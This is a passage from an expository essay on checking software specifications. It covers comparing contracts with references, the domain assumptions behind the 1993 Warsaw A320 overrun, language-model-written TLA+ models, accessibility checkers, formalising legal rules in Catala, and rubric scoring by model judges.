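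Testing the finished program is less informative than testing the contract. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejects any contract that doesn't refer to a specification predicate. On one Rust benchmark, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) on the LeetCode problems from VeriContest. Weak contracts could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the test setup or in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes.

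Passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is good either, because a correct program can easily come with a contract that would also accept a wrong one. On the LeetCode problems, 1,316 programs verified and passed their tests, but only 535 of them (41 percent) also passed Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. Some of the others may have failed only because a model couldn't find the proof that the comparison needs.

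### Comparing a contract with a reference in both directions

Even thousands of tests cover only the cases they contain. If somebody has already written a contract that others trust, a verifier can compare the two on all inputs. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of the new contract, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. The contracts are equivalent if four implications hold:

| Implication | Meaning | If it is false, the new contract is |
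|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The new contract allows every input that the reference allows | Too weak, because a program may do anything on the excluded inputs |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | Every output that the new contract permits is one that the reference permits | Too weak, because it admits wrong outputs |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The new contract allows no input that the reference excludes | Too strong, because the program has to handle extra inputs |
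| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The new contract permits every output that the reference permits | Too strong, because it rejects right outputs |

For the shortest-list contract, only Q ⇒ Q₀ is false, and the output [9] is a counterexample. For the contract for a non-negative "maximum", both Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q are false, because it permits 0 for [5,3,7] and rejects -3 for [-5,-3].

Papers name these results inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call a contract "sound" if the first two implications hold and "complete" if the last two do. Xie and colleagues call a specification "sound" if every correct program satisfies it and "complete" if no wrong program does. The shortest-list contract is therefore complete but unsound under Wang's definitions, and sound but incomplete under Xie's. Readers should check the definitions before comparing percentages from different papers.

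If the verifier proves all four implications, the two contracts agree on every input. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the implication may be true but too hard for the verifier, or false only on inputs that both contracts exclude. Suppose two contracts for the maximum of a list both exclude the empty list, but only one has a postcondition that would allow the result 0 for it. The postconditions differ only on the empty list, so any program that meets one contract also meets the other.

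Wang and colleagues applied all three checks to Verus programs that five language models had written, together with their contracts, for 762 tasks. The models produced 13,716 files, and Verus accepted about half. The researchers could evaluate 7,081 of the accepted ones:

| Result among 7,081 accepted programs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contract proved empty | 104 | 1.5% |
| Failed a test with a known answer, a wrong output or an invalid input | 1,672 | 23.6% |
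| Verifier failed to prove at least one of the four implications | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| Flagged by at least one check | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| Passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |

The remaining 296 programs had no flag, but at least one check on them didn't finish.

Some of the contracts outside the 42.3 percent may be correct, because for 2,083 of the flagged programs the only evidence of a fault is a failed proof. The other flagged programs, about a quarter of all accepted programs, have a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract is empty. If the references are right, between a quarter and slightly more than half of the accepted contracts are faulty. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are far behind current ones, so newer models would probably do better.

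Acceptance rates can also rank tools in the wrong order. With both systems running GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0 percent of the programs from AutoVerus and 73.4 percent of those from StarVerus. But about one in eight of the AutoVerus contracts had a postcondition that is always true, compared with one in 250 from StarVerus. The emptiness check rarely finds anything, but without it AutoVerus would have looked better.

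Verus proved the contract equivalent to the reference for only 63.2 percent of the 4,749 programs that passed every test. To find out what the tests miss, the researchers made 943 small changes to contracts that matched their references, and proved that each change made the contract stronger or weaker. The tests detected 82 percent of the changes. They caught nearly all the contracts that excluded valid inputs, but none of the 72 whose postcondition was too strong.

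Tests whose known answers come from running a program can miss a contract that is too strong. Suppose a function may return any position of a value in an array, but the program always returns the first one. If somebody strengthens the contract to demand the first position, all the known answers still satisfy it. To detect the change, a user would need a correct answer that the program never gives. The tests averaged only about 15 per task, and more of the same kind would catch some of the weakened contracts but not this strengthened one.

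### What the checks themselves rest on

The comparison depends on the quality of the reference. Wang and colleagues looked for suspicious references, such as those that several models' contracts exceeded in the same way, and selected 61 of the 762. After review, they labelled 36 of the 61 as probably defective. Twenty omitted a guarantee, seven contained a wrong condition, six were vacuous, and three concerned properties that a Verus contract can't express. Because the sample wasn't random, the 59 percent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, where these 36 make up about 5 percent. The reviewers compared the references with the programs, not with the original requests, so they would have missed any misreading shared by the reference and the program.

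Tests check the contract and a reference checks the tests, but something then has to check the reference, which looks like the start of an endless regress. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that the final oracle is always a person. The relocation argument seems to apply again, since each check moves the difficulty to the next one.

Checking is circular when the evidence comes from the thing being checked. Wang and colleagues point out that this applies to the tests and the reference in their study. A wrong output becomes a test only if the reference rejects it. One defective reference, for the minimum of an array, didn't require the result to be an element of the array. No test could expose this defect, because the reference wrongly accepts the outputs that would reveal it. Testing a contract on a faulty program's answers is equally circular if the contract was copied from that program, as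 with misled specifications.

Even weak evidence can help test a reference specification if it comes from another source. Eleven accepted contracts for the minimum of an array, from five models, all required the result to be an element of the array. None deserved more trust than the reference, but together they gave people a good reason to check it. Adding the missing condition to the reference still allowed the original program to verify, and made ten of the eleven contracts provably equivalent to the reference.

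Several checks together can catch more faulty contracts if they don't all rely on the same reference. Suppose 30 of 100 contracts are faulty, and each of three checks accepts every good contract and half of the faulty ones. If the checks miss faults independently, about 4 of the 74 contracts that pass all three are faulty, or 5 percent. If all three rely on the same reference and miss the same faults, 15 of the 85 that pass are faulty, or 18 percent, and adding more such checks doesn't lower that share.

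The models that corrected the reference for the minimum may share other mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven unrelated people. VeriContest has a better outside check, because the websites that publish the problems also test submitted programs. Its contracts had to fit programs that had passed those tests, though a contract that was too weak could also fit them.

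Planted faults also avoid this problem, because they can test a check without anyone knowing what the user wants. The 943 altered contracts were used this way to evaluate the tests, much as Cornish and colleagues planted false steps in mathematical arguments to test translation systems. Someone who adopts a check can do the same on a small scale by deleting one condition from a contract they trust and seeing whether the check detects the deletion. The result gives no information about conditions that nobody thought of, such as a refund for a returned parcel.

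Validating contracts is becoming a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce. Xie and colleagues reported in 2026 that the best model could prove about 14 percent of their programs correct in one attempt. Later that year, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues) reported that Claude Opus 5.5, with repeated attempts, had proved every theorem for 1,007 of the benchmark's problems at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The verifier uses its own notation, so a tool and a model first had to restate every contract.

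The benchmark's tests could validate only 658 of the restated contracts. An agent or a tool checked another 171 individually. For the remaining 178, the company relied on reviews of two random samples of 20, which found no errors. One sample came from a group of 134 contracts, and if 13 of those had been faulty, the sample would still have included none of them about 11 percent of the time. The company reported these results about its own product, but it is unusually open about which kind of evidence it had for which contracts.

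People are still the last resort, but they can judge a contract one case at a time. Goldweber and colleagues recommend writing small proofs about chosen cases. For example, a developer might ask the verifier to prove that a sorting contract rejects [42,500] as the sorted form of [42,1,500]. If the proof fails, the developer tries to prove that the contract accepts this output. If that succeeds, the contract is too weak, and the developer has an example of a wrong output it allows. If both proofs fail, the developer has to help the verifier find a proof. The cases can also be ranges, such as every output shorter than the input.

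Deciding whether [42,500] is a sorted form of [42,1,500] is far easier than deciding whether a contract for sorting is right, so checking specifications doesn't lead to an endless regress. Choosing the cases is still difficult, and people sometimes get even simple ones wrong. Lahiri's check rejected a correct contract for cubing a number because someone had copied the cube of 5 into a test as 25.

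## Checking what a specification assumes about the code and the world

A contract can pass all of these tests and still fail its user, because people usually want something that no program controls directly. The owner of a building wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button, but the lift's software can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built their account of requirements on this difference. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the world that the customer wants to be true. A specification is a condition on the events and states that the world shares with the machine, such as the motor switching on. Meeting the specification helps the customer only if the world also behaves in certain ways that the software can't influence. Statements about this behaviour are domain assumptions,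 like the shopkeeper's assumption that each customer has one customer number. With W for these statements, S for the specification and R for the requirement, engineers have to show that

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification S can require the software to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and the software has still met its specification.

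Sometimes no software specification can give customers what they want. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't detect who got out, so the customer needs different equipment, not better software.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground, the pilots could not use the spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift, or the thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward.

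Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions under which each device works:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | The struts of both main landing gears carry enough weight to compress, at least 6,300 kg each |
| Spoilers | The same, or the wheels of both main gears turn faster than 72 knots |
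| Wheel brakes, in normal mode | The wheels of both main gears turn faster than 80 percent of a reference speed |

There is a good reason for such conditions, since a reverser that opens in flight can bring an aircraft down. For the reversers, the reasoning has this form:

- **R:** When the pilots select the reversers, they open if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- **S:** When the pilots select the reversers, they open if and only if both struts are compressed.
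- **W:** The aircraft is on the ground if and only if both struts are compressed.

Replacing "both struts are compressed" in S with "the aircraft is on the ground" gives R. At Warsaw, S held throughout, but W was false for nine seconds. The pilots had kept extra speed because other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they had banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings still carried so much of the weight that the left strut did not compress until 1,525 metres. The spoilers would have pressed the aircraft onto its wheels, but they couldn't open until enough weight was on the wheels. The commission estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

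In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde traces the accident to another assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This is false during aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a film of water. The commission thought that aquaplaning had probably begun at the start of the rollout, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear came down. The strut, however, stayed uncompressed because the landing was fast, light and banked, not because of the water. The spoilers needed only one of two conditions to deploy, and the landing met neither.

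The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design among the influences on their actions. The tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. The commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, which the crew had lacked. According to RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a later causal analysis found fundamental factors that the commission had mentioned but left out of its list of causes.

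W combines two assumptions. The first, that an aircraft on the ground has compressed struts, was false at Warsaw. The design relies on the second, that an aircraft with compressed struts is on the ground, to keep the reversers from opening in the air. Loosening the condition to require only one compressed strut would have made the first assumption fail less often, but might have made the second fail more often.

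### A sum that is too large

Assumptions about the platform can also fail. Binary search looks for a number in an ordered array by checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the number. If `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part that remains, the textbook line is:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* includes a proof of binary search, and Joshua Bloch based the version in Java's standard library on Bentley's. In 2006, Bloch reported that the line `int mid = (low + high) / 2;` fails on very long arrays. Java's ordinary integers go up to 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.4 billion, the sum becomes -1,694,967,296 and `mid` becomes -847,483,648, so the program crashes. The bug appears only in arrays of more than about a billion elements, and it went unnoticed for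 about nine years.

The proof is correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but a sum of machine integers can overflow. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids this, and a verifier can check that no overflow occurs. Verus, for example, requires a proof that a sum fits into the machine's integers, so it would reject the textbook line `(low + high) / 2` unless the contract limited the array's length.

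The strut assumption can't be removed in this way. Jackson notes that programmers can treat the computer as a formal system because engineers carefully built it to do what its manual says. Nobody built the rest of the world to match a manual, and any general statement about it may have unlisted exceptions. So a verifier can check many assumptions about the platform, but people have to investigate the ones about runways and customers.

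### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

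In Chapar, for example, a message that arrived twice could break the proven guarantee. The proof assumed that messages would not be duplicated, but the underlying network protocol allows duplicates.

Reviews and tests found no bugs in the protocols. They can't show that none remain, but the result is good evidence for verification, because the protocols servers use to coordinate are notoriously hard to get right. If verification only moved the difficulty into specifications, we would expect most of the bugs to be there, but only three were. All three systems were research projects, so their unverified code may have received less care than the code of a commercial product. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool for testing the places where verified and unverified code meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Assumptions about the unverified code are therefore fairly easy to test once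 somebody knows where to look.

### Code without a specification has the same problem

Domain assumptions do not support the relocation argument. If nobody had written a specification for the A320's reversers, the code would have taken the place of S, and the requirement would still have depended on W. The reversers would have stayed shut for the same nine seconds. Getting W right is a third problem, separate from writing the specification and writing the code, and programmers face it even if they skip the specification. This problem also limits the partial-capture view, because adding conditions to S can't correct a false statement in W.

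A specification could still make the assumptions easier to find, since anyone who wants to prove R has to write W down. But most proofs show only that the code meets S, and W often stays as unstated as it is in ordinary programming. Someone who hears that a system is "verified" may then be less likely to ask about W.

When engineers verify a model instead of the code itself, they make one new assumption, that the code behaves like the model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the company Runtime Verification, warn that a language model that reads code and writes a formal model produces only its own interpretation of the code. The formal model can leave out an error path, and the proofs will still succeed.

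### The Raft in the textbook and the Raft in the code

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a research team that asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its servers in agreement. The model passed the syntax check and ran in the model checker TLC. But Claude had essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and included very little about how Etcd works.

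*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the source code of eleven systems and asked for TLA+ models. The benchmark checks each TLA+ model's syntax, then whether TLC can run it, then whether it agrees with recordings of the real system, and finally whether it satisfies properties that the system should have. The current version cuts the recordings into single steps, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. A TLA+ model passes a step if the same action can take it from the first state to the second.

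In the SIGOPS article, leading language models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on agreement with the running system and 41 percent on the properties. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, shows two ways to go wrong:

- In the real system, a server that receives a new vote from another server overwrites the old one. The model kept both. With three servers, a withdrawn vote could then help make up a majority of two, so the model could reach states that the real system never reaches.
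- A real server at voting round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 and then processes the message. The model refused such messages, so it could never reach states that occur in every election.

The first mistake makes the model too weak and can cause false alarms. The second makes it too strong and is more dangerous, because a model checker will not find a bug in a state that the model never reaches.

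Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, shows how little the other checks can reveal. He had four Claude models describe a spinlock, which lets one thread at a time use a resource, in a prescribed form of JavaScript. All four descriptions passed the checks on syntax, running and properties. He then compared them with 28 recorded steps:

| Model | Steps reproduced, of 28 | Steps that changed the lock, of 22 |
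|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku's description never left its initial state, so no thread could ever take the lock. It satisfied the safety properties trivially, just as a vacuous contract verifies, and it reproduced six steps only because nothing changed in them. Some of the low scores came from the form prescribed for the descriptions. Fable 5's lock release worked when the description ran from the beginning, but it depended on a bookkeeping variable that the comparison did not set. With a simpler form, all 40 descriptions of the spinlock and a second small system passed every check. None of the 20 descriptions of Etcd's Raft did, although a handwritten one reproduced all 97 recorded steps.

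Those models had one attempt each. The SIGOPS article reports that Specula, the SysMoBench team's own agent for writing TLA+ models, gets full marks for agreement and properties on the current tasks. An independent test would be more convincing, but the improvement is plausible because an agent can run its model and correct it. The blog review *SysMoBench* (2026) points out that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are essentially variations on getting servers to agree, so success there may not carry over to other kinds of system.

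An inaccurate model can still be useful for finding bugs, because engineers can check a suspected bug in the code. Cheng and colleagues report that generated models reproduced known bugs in five systems. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. But if the model checker finds no bugs, that is evidence about the code only to the extent that the model matches the code.

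### Finding false assumptions

The easiest remedy is to write the assumptions down and look for ways each could be false. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. The engineer negates the assumption and asks what could make the motor speed up when the driver doesn't want to start. One answer is the air conditioning, which is very likely to come on in hot weather. The designers could then have the driver release the handbrake with a dedicated button instead. The method depends on somebody thinking of the air conditioning, but engineers can work out what else speeds up the motor much more easily than they can work out what they have forgotten.

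A program can also check its assumptions while it runs. Java has an addition function that reports an error instead of wrapping around, so a binary search that used it would stop at the faulty sum. For the A320, a monitor could have compared the strut readings with the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The flight recorder showed a height of 0 feet from the moment the right wheels touched, while the left strut was still uncompressed. But the altimeter also read 2 feet for one second during the landing, so it can't reliably distinguish an aircraft on the runway from one just above it, and detecting a conflict would not have settled whether to open the reversers.

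The most direct way to check a model of existing code is to compare recorded runs of the code with the model, as SysMoBench does. If the model can run, a tool can also compare it with the program on generated inputs, as Amazon's engineers did for ShardStore. Either way, the comparison covers only what the runs exercised. In one SysMoBench test, the recording contained no use of one lock operation, so the comparison could not check how the model handled it.

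The recordings also have to come from the real system. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined card payment software that Claude models had written for his own restaurant. He tested it against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. The code and the emulator contained the same mistake about the format of the service's responses, so a series of recovery steps worked in the tests but could never have run against the real service. No number of runs on the emulator would have revealed this correlated error about the world, but a single request to the payment company's own test system did.

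Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules based on a definition of the programming language. Engineers can prove such rules correct, as the developers of CompCert did for a compiler, and correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Having a language model translate the code statement by statement is less reliable. In the 2025 tests by Cheng and colleagues, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with Etcd's Raft only from 8 to 15 percent. But a rule-based translation tends to be nearly as detailed as the code, so it is hard to review. People may still need a shorter, readable specification and a proof that the translated code meets it, as the seL4 team wrote for its kernel.

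## Handling intent that resists formal statement

The A320's designers knew exactly what they wanted from the reversers, even though the software had to infer from a strut whether the aircraft was on the ground. Many users can't state their wish that precisely, for one of four reasons:

- They want more or less of something measurable, such as speed, but no particular threshold is obviously right.
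- They care about people's experience, such as how easy a website is to use.
- They use a standard such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", whose meaning depends on the circumstances.
- They don't know what they want until they see a result.

A program always does something definite, so skipping the specification doesn't avoid the choice of what it should do. In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, researchers without access to the code that calculates French housing benefits rebuilt it from the legal rules and talked to the officials who had written those rules. The paper identifies three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

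### "Search should feel fast"

Suppose the shop's owner wants a search that feels fast, and a programmer turns this into "95 percent of queries take less than 200 milliseconds". Anyone can check this against a log, but it doesn't separate good programs from bad ones:

| Program | Meets the target? | What customers experience |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of queries take 50 ms, the rest 20 seconds | Yes | Somebody who searches 20 times has a 56% chance of at least one very long wait |
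| Every query shows results after 150 ms and reorders them a second later | Yes | The list moves as they tap, and they open the wrong item |
| Every query takes 300 ms, with the right item at the top | No | They find what they want and don't notice the delay |

The first program may be even worse than it looks. If the slow queries are the long ones, a customer who always searches by part number waits 20 seconds every time.

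As with the lift, there is a requirement R (search feels fast), a specification S (the 200-millisecond target) and a domain assumption W (search feels fast to customers whenever a program meets the target). The table shows that W is false, so the owner can add the conditions that 99.9 percent of queries finish within a second and that results don't move once they have appeared. These rule out both annoying programs, but the target is still too strong because it rejects the program that customers like.

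The owner can't find the right threshold by analyzing the code. A common rule of thumb from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen is that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous and one within a second doesn't interrupt people's train of thought, so 200 milliseconds is one of many possible choices. The owner could delay the search by different amounts for randomly chosen customers and see when they start to give up. The specification also has to state where to measure, since a customer with a poor phone connection may wait a second even if the server answers in 150 milliseconds.

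Requirements engineers have a way to record such choices. In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed treating qualities like performance and security as goals that a design satisfies to a sufficient degree, instead of conditions that are either true or false. These goals were later called softgoals. Engineers break a softgoal into narrower ones and mark how each design decision helps or hurts them. For example, storing the results of common searches helps speed but hurts accuracy, because the stored results may include an item that has just sold out.

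A verifier cannot prove that a program meets a softgoal, but the softgoal keeps the reason for the 200-millisecond target next to the number. A later programmer who finds the target hard to meet can see that the owner wanted search to feel fast, and can ask whether 300 milliseconds would do.

### What an accessibility checker can detect

A wish for a website that is easy to use can also become precise without becoming formal. "Nine out of ten new customers can buy an item within three minutes without help" is a clear condition, but only people can check it. Small tests also miss rare problems. A test with five people has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing a barrier that stops one customer in 50. Such tests often miss barriers for people with disabilities, so specialists have collected many of these barriers in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines.

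A machine can check some of these criteria completely. For small text, the guidelines require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5, calculated as (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. On a white background, the grey `#767676` passes with 4.54 and the slightly lighter `#777777` fails with 4.48, although hardly anyone could tell them apart. The threshold is debatable in the same way as the 200 milliseconds, but millions of websites can use it without repeating the debate.

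Checking other criteria requires understanding the page. *Accessibility Fails*, a web page of deliberate mistakes, includes a list of mushrooms with the advice that the green ones are safe to eat and the red ones are deadly. A colour-blind reader may be unable to tell which is which. To detect this, a checker would have to determine that the colours carry information that appears nowhere else. Similarly, a checker can find a missing image description more easily than one that describes the wrong thing.

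The UK's Government Digital Service tested ten free or free-to-try accessibility checkers on a page it had built with 143 accessibility failures. According to *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), the best tool reported 37 percent of the failures as errors or warnings. Counting prompts to inspect something by hand, the best result was 41 percent, and Google's developer tools found 17 percent. All ten tools missed 42 failures (29 percent), including links identified only by colour. A team that fixed everything the best tool reported as an error or warning would still have left about 90 failures.

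The team later tried more tools on the same page, and three of them found 28 or 29 percent of the problems. One commenter on the post said that no real page looks like the test page, and that tools that avoid false alarms will inevitably miss more, while another thought the results were too flattering because the page had no date pickers or similar controls, which checkers handle badly.

Deque, which develops the checker axe, reported a higher share in 2021: automated tests found 57 percent of the issues in its first audits of customers' websites. That figure counts every occurrence, so low contrast that recurs throughout a site raises it considerably, whereas the Government Digital Service tried to include many different barriers. Deque also sells the tests, so it has an interest in a high figure. In these studies, a single checker found between about a sixth and slightly more than half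 of the barriers, depending on the tool and how barriers were counted.

"The site passes an accessibility checker" is a useful partial specification but a poor definition of an accessible site. It is also imprecise unless it names the checker. For one page on GOV.UK, *Scan Report* (2026) lists 2 "unique" findings from axe and 22 from another checker, ALFA, though some of the gap may come from how the two count. The British government combines mainly automated tests on a small sample of a site's pages with detailed tests of more pages against every relevant criterion, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*.

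### Rules that cannot foresee every case

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of rules. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so Hart argued that their aim is partly undecided too. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car, and more careful drafting can't express a decision that nobody has made.

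Suppose the shop accepts returns "within a reasonable time". A limit of 30 days would reject a customer who spent six weeks in hospital and accept four-week-old flowers. The owner can specify the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a person:

- Flowers always go to a member of staff for a decision.
- The program refunds anything else that comes back within 14 days.
- It refuses anything else that comes back after a year.
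- Between those limits, a member of staff decides.

A verifier can prove that the program never refuses a 40-day-old return without a decision from the staff, which is probably the guarantee that matters most to the customer. The program doesn't have to determine whether 40 days is reasonable. The same approach works for "appropriate" language in product reviews, where the program could publish or block the obvious cases and leave the rest to staff.

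Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit rules, shows how much of the law one can formalize and what remains. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) restrict Catala to areas such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the law roughly defines a calculation. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together and put each piece of code next to the paragraph it translates. Statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later, so Catala lets programmers write them in that order.

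One of the texts, Section 121 of the US tax code, exempts home sellers from tax on up to $250,000 of the gain if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. Translating about 15 percent of the section took four two-hour sessions. The program adds up the periods in which the house was the seller's principal residence, but it takes those periods as input. A seller who divided each year between two houses has to determine when the house was the principal residence before the calculation can start. The programmer also has to decide whether "two years" means 730 days or, with a leap year, 731.

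The formal version was still useful. Merigoux and colleagues translated the 27 articles on French family benefits and compared their program with the code behind the government's online simulator. The simulator wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, and its developers corrected it. Checking the translation was harder. After a short introduction, 18 law students read the code for Section 121, in which the researchers had reversed a comparison. The researchers found the results encouraging, since the students had no programming experience and were French. But of the seven students who said they could certify that the code matched the law, five had missed the error, even though the legal text was beside the code.

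Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, explains why some vagueness should remain. Legislators can repair an ambiguous sentence or two articles that conflict, but they often leave terms vague on purpose. In court, people can argue for the interpretation that favours them, whereas a program applies its designer's interpretation. The program could let users choose between interpretations, but each one costs money to add, and nobody can foresee them all. Tax offices can't wait for the courts, because their software has to work before any judge has ruled on a new provision. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on imaginary cases beforehand, and that these rulings would carry less authority than rulings on real cases.

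Until then, officials can at least record who made each decision. The French tax office, DGFiP, has a public repository for its income-tax program in Catala, with a label for tickets whose legal interpretations the office has approved. An older technique is to assume that every vague condition is met and qualify the answer accordingly. *Scoping AI & Law Projects* (Merigoux, 2023) quotes researchers who did this in 1986 when they turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. In the shop example, the same approach would give the answer that the customer gets a refund provided that 40 days is reasonable. The researchers considered adding rules of thumb from earlier cases but decided not to, partly because such rules don't cover every case.

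### Wishes that form on seeing a result

William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that engineers can't finish a specification before they start to implement it. One of their reasons is that the available technology may force a change. For example, the specification of a stack, a list in which one adds and removes items at the top, may allow any number of items. If the programmer stores the stack in an array, its depth may be limited, and the specification has to mention the limit. Their other reason is that an implementation can suggest new wishes. A programmer who builds a text editor's search command from an existing routine may find that the routine also accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. Users who had never asked for this feature may then want it in the specification.

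Writing a specification can teach people what they want, as building the program can. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* describes how making rules precise reveals that two rules conflict or that no rule covers a case. It concludes that a specification clear enough to work is already close to code, which is the argument that specifications only move the difficulty. But if people learn what they want by being precise, a few lines that state what must hold can teach them some of it before they have a program.

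A prototype, a rough version built to learn from, can help someone write a specification rather than replace it. Berry and Wing (1984) compared two methods that had produced good software, one starting with a specification and the other with a prototype. They noted that in both, the programmer who writes the final program is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time, and suggested that this may matter more than the choice of method. Coding agents now let users produce a prototype with very little effort, but a user who keeps the first version because it looks right skips the second round of thinking.

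The user can get much of the benefit of that second round by turning each reaction into a property. Suppose the owner of an online shop tries its new search, sees a sold-out kettle at the top and objects. The programmer adds the rule that no sold-out item appears above an available one. A week later, the owner types the exact name of a sold-out lamp and finds it below 30 other lamps. The rule was too strong, so they exempt exact matches. The owner could not have written either version beforehand, but both are easy to check, and the second will catch an agent that breaks the ordering months later.

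When a prototype is the only specification, nobody can tell which of its features the owner wanted and which are accidents. *Agile Specifications*, by Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues, proposed an interpreter that would run ordinary code mixed with statements of what a result must satisfy. Users could try a feature before anyone had written an algorithm for it. Like any solver, the interpreter would work only for small cases.

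Swartout and Balzer were therefore right about the order of work, and their argument shows that engineers can't write a complete specification and then hand it over. It doesn't show that specifications are useless, because the engineers in their examples end up with a better specification.

### Rubrics that a language model scores

A written rubric is a middle ground between a formula and a user's opinion for judging qualities such as politeness or clarity. It lists criteria in ordinary language with a score for each, such as 0, 1 or 2 points for "answers the customer's question", and a language model applies it to every output. The criteria can be as vague as the user's wish, but the model can still score thousands of replies overnight. Unlike a verifier's proof, a good score is only evidence that a reply has these qualities, and the evidence is stronger the more closely the model's scores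 match people's.

Models can agree closely with human graders when the criteria are narrow. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that a model gave exactly the same score as psychologists on 91.8 percent of 1,080 items from task-specific rubrics. When they differed, the model most often gave full marks for something the psychologists considered half done. Even at this rate, if disagreements were independent, the model would match the psychologists on all ten items of a rubric for only about 43 percent of outputs.

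Models are less reliable at open-ended judgements. Across 13 medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between models' and experts' scores from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counselling had one of the lowest correlations, at 0.48 for GPT-4o.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared criteria on the same material. Three people and five models scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. "Task quality" asked whether an answer met requirements that one can verify, while the researchers counted the other two criteria as subjective:

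| Average correlation between | Task quality | Acceptable language | Made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two models | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| A model and a person | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

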